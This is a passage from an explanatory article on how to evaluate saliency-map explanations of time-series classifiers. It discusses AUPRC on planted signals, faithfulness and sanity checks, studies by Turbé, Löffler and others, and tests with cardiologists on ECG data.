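Rescaling can leak information about the class into every time step. In the sine wave data above, the background noise has a variance of 1 in both classes. A wave of height 1 on 40% of the steps adds 0.2 to the variance of the whole series, and a wave of height 2 adds 0.8. If each series is then rescaled to a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the noise outside the planted window falls to 0.91 in the weak class and 0.75 in the strong one. If a classifier used this difference, an explanation that highlighted the background would be correct, but AUPRC would count it as an error.

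A classifier can also use only part of the planted signal. Turbé and colleagues criticize the 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues on this point, because it assumes that a model uses all of the planted block and nothing outside it. When Baer and colleagues planted a raised level, the explainers seemed to give high scores mainly to the points where the level changed. The network may need only those points, but AUPRC is calculated as if every raised step should score high.

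Finally, the evidence for one class may not be located at any particular point in the series. A network can recognise a strong wave by its high peaks and assign everything else to the weak class. The evidence for "weak" is then the absence of high peaks anywhere, so a map that does not highlight the weak wave is not necessarily wrong. This could explain part of the lower AUPRC for class 0.

Turbé and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts harder. In their artificial data, a classifier has to add the frequencies of two short waves in different channels and compare the sum with a threshold. It can't determine the class from a single channel or the average level, so it has to use both waves, though it still doesn't need every time step in them.

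### Single series and other measures

An average can hide failures even within a class. In *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024) corrupted the 15% of time steps in each artificial series that were ranked highest by DeepSHAP, a variant of SHAP for neural networks. The predicted probability fell by 66% on average, a good result. But of the four series they show in detail, it fell sharply in two and hardly at all in the other two. In the latter two, the top-ranked steps were scattered over the whole series instead of concentrated on the short burst that defined the class.

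A doctor who wants to know why a model flagged one patient needs the explanation for that patient to be right. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distribution of scores as well as the average. They caution that a small fall can also mean the prediction was far from the boundary between the classes, so even removing the right evidence wouldn't change it much.

Other tests measure different properties. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, applied six measures to nine explainers:

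| Measure | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Sanity | Changes when random numbers replace the network's weights |
| Faithfulness | Highlights values whose removal lowers the model's score |
| Sensitivity | Differs between the most and least likely class |
| Robustness | Stays similar after a small change to the input |
| Stability | Highlights similar features in series of the same class |
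| Localisation | Highlights the stretch that belongs to the predicted class |

The six measures were almost uncorrelated, and no explainer was consistently best on all of them. A paper that reports only one measure can therefore make almost any reasonable explainer look best.

The sanity check is especially useful because it needs no replacement values or planted answer. It randomises the network layer by layer, starting at the output, and compares the maps before and after. The version of ShapeX that draws its map without querying the classifier would fail, since its map wouldn't change. But a map of random numbers would pass, because it changes every time. The check can therefore detect an explanation that ignores the model, but it can't confirm that an explanation describes the model correctly.

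Löffler and colleagues themselves point out that faithfulness is biased towards explainers that work in the same units the test replaces, whether single steps or whole stretches. How researchers remove the data can therefore influence a comparison between a segment-based explainer and an ordinary saliency map.

### What readers prefer and what they understand

An alternative is to compare a map with what an observer or specialist expects, as early evaluations often did. Turbé and colleagues cite the heartbeat study by Neves, Folgado and colleagues as an example, and object that such comparisons assume a network uses the same features as a human expert. Löffler and colleagues also warn that tests based on human judgement can overlook what the model does and hide spurious correlations.

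Most cardiologists, for example, would probably prefer a map that highlights the medically meaningful waves in an ECG5000 heartbeat, even if the classifier relied on the last few readings. Their preference would be evidence that the map is plausible, but not that it shows what the classifier used.

Readers' opinions still matter in judging whether an explanation is usable. Neves (2021) argues in a dissertation on heartbeat classifiers that most explainers treat the time points in a series as independent, although people rely on their order when making a decision.

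Researchers can measure how well people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its output and comparing those who have studied explanations with those who haven't. The results depend on which series they use for the test. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 heartbeats correctly, a cardiologist who diagnoses all of them correctly will match its output 95 times without knowing how it works. On a set where the classifier gets 50 right and 50 wrong, the same cardiologist would match it only 50 times. If an equally skilled cardiologist matched it 70 times after studying the explanations, they would have learned something about the classifier's mistakes.

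Readers should also not see the explanations during the test. Otherwise, they may guess the label from the position of the highlighted part. This is the same signalling problem that learned masks have, with a person in place of the second network. If readers can guess this way, a high score doesn't show that they could predict what the classifier would do with a new heartbeat.

Once an explanation has passed other tests, specialists have a different role, which is to judge whether the network's way of reaching a decision is sound. After their evaluation, Turbé and colleagues examined a network that detects right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The map from Shapley value sampling highlighted a compact part of the signal that cardiologists also use for this diagnosis. But it also indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one of the twelve channels,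 whereas common diagnostic criteria use others as well. A cardiologist can judge whether it is safe to make the diagnosis this way. To check whether the network really ignores the other channels, one can change them and record its output.
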